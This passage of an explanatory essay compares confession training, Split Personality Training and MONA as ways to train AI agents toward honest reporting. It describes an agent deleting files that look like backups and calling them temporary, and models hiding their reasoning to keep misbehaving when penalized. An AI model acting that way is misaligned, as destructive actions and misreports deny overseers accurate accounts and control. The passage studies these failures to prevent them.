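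In a spring 2026 project, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the method also led models to make more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in the training examples. This may be because half of the example answers are false.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to avoid such side effects. It points out that confessions train the same network that writes the answers, so this training could in theory affect the answers even though the rewards are separate. It puts the honest reporter into a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behavior. The reporter still has to be trained to tell the truth.

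### Before the act and after it

MONA and confessions both separate rewards so that the agent has less reason to use one part of its output to improve the grade for another. MONA does not add the reward for a later step to the reward for an earlier one, and OpenAI keeps the reward for the answer separate from the reward for the confession.

The grader has a different job in each method. MONA's overseer has to predict whether an action will help, while the judge of a confession has to decide whether a report is accurate, which is often easier once the work is finished. In the backup case, a good overseer would give the deletion a low score, and training would make such deletions rarer. A good confession would tell the hosting company that the agent deleted files that looked like backups and called them temporary, but it wouldn't restore the backups.

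Neither method has strong evidence from the long tasks that agents now perform. The language-model experiments with MONA used only two-step tasks, and OpenAI describes its confession training as a small proof of concept.

The methods could complement each other, since a confession might reveal a single misleading step that MONA's overseer had approved. Developers would then be tempted to lower the approval score whenever the agent admits something. That would penalize honesty again, and the agent could learn to stop confessing. Similarly, the models that Baker and others studied could disguise their reasoning and keep misbehaving when penalized for what they wrote in it. It would be safer to use confessions to find and repair faulty tasks and graders, while leaving the reward for the confessed run unchanged.
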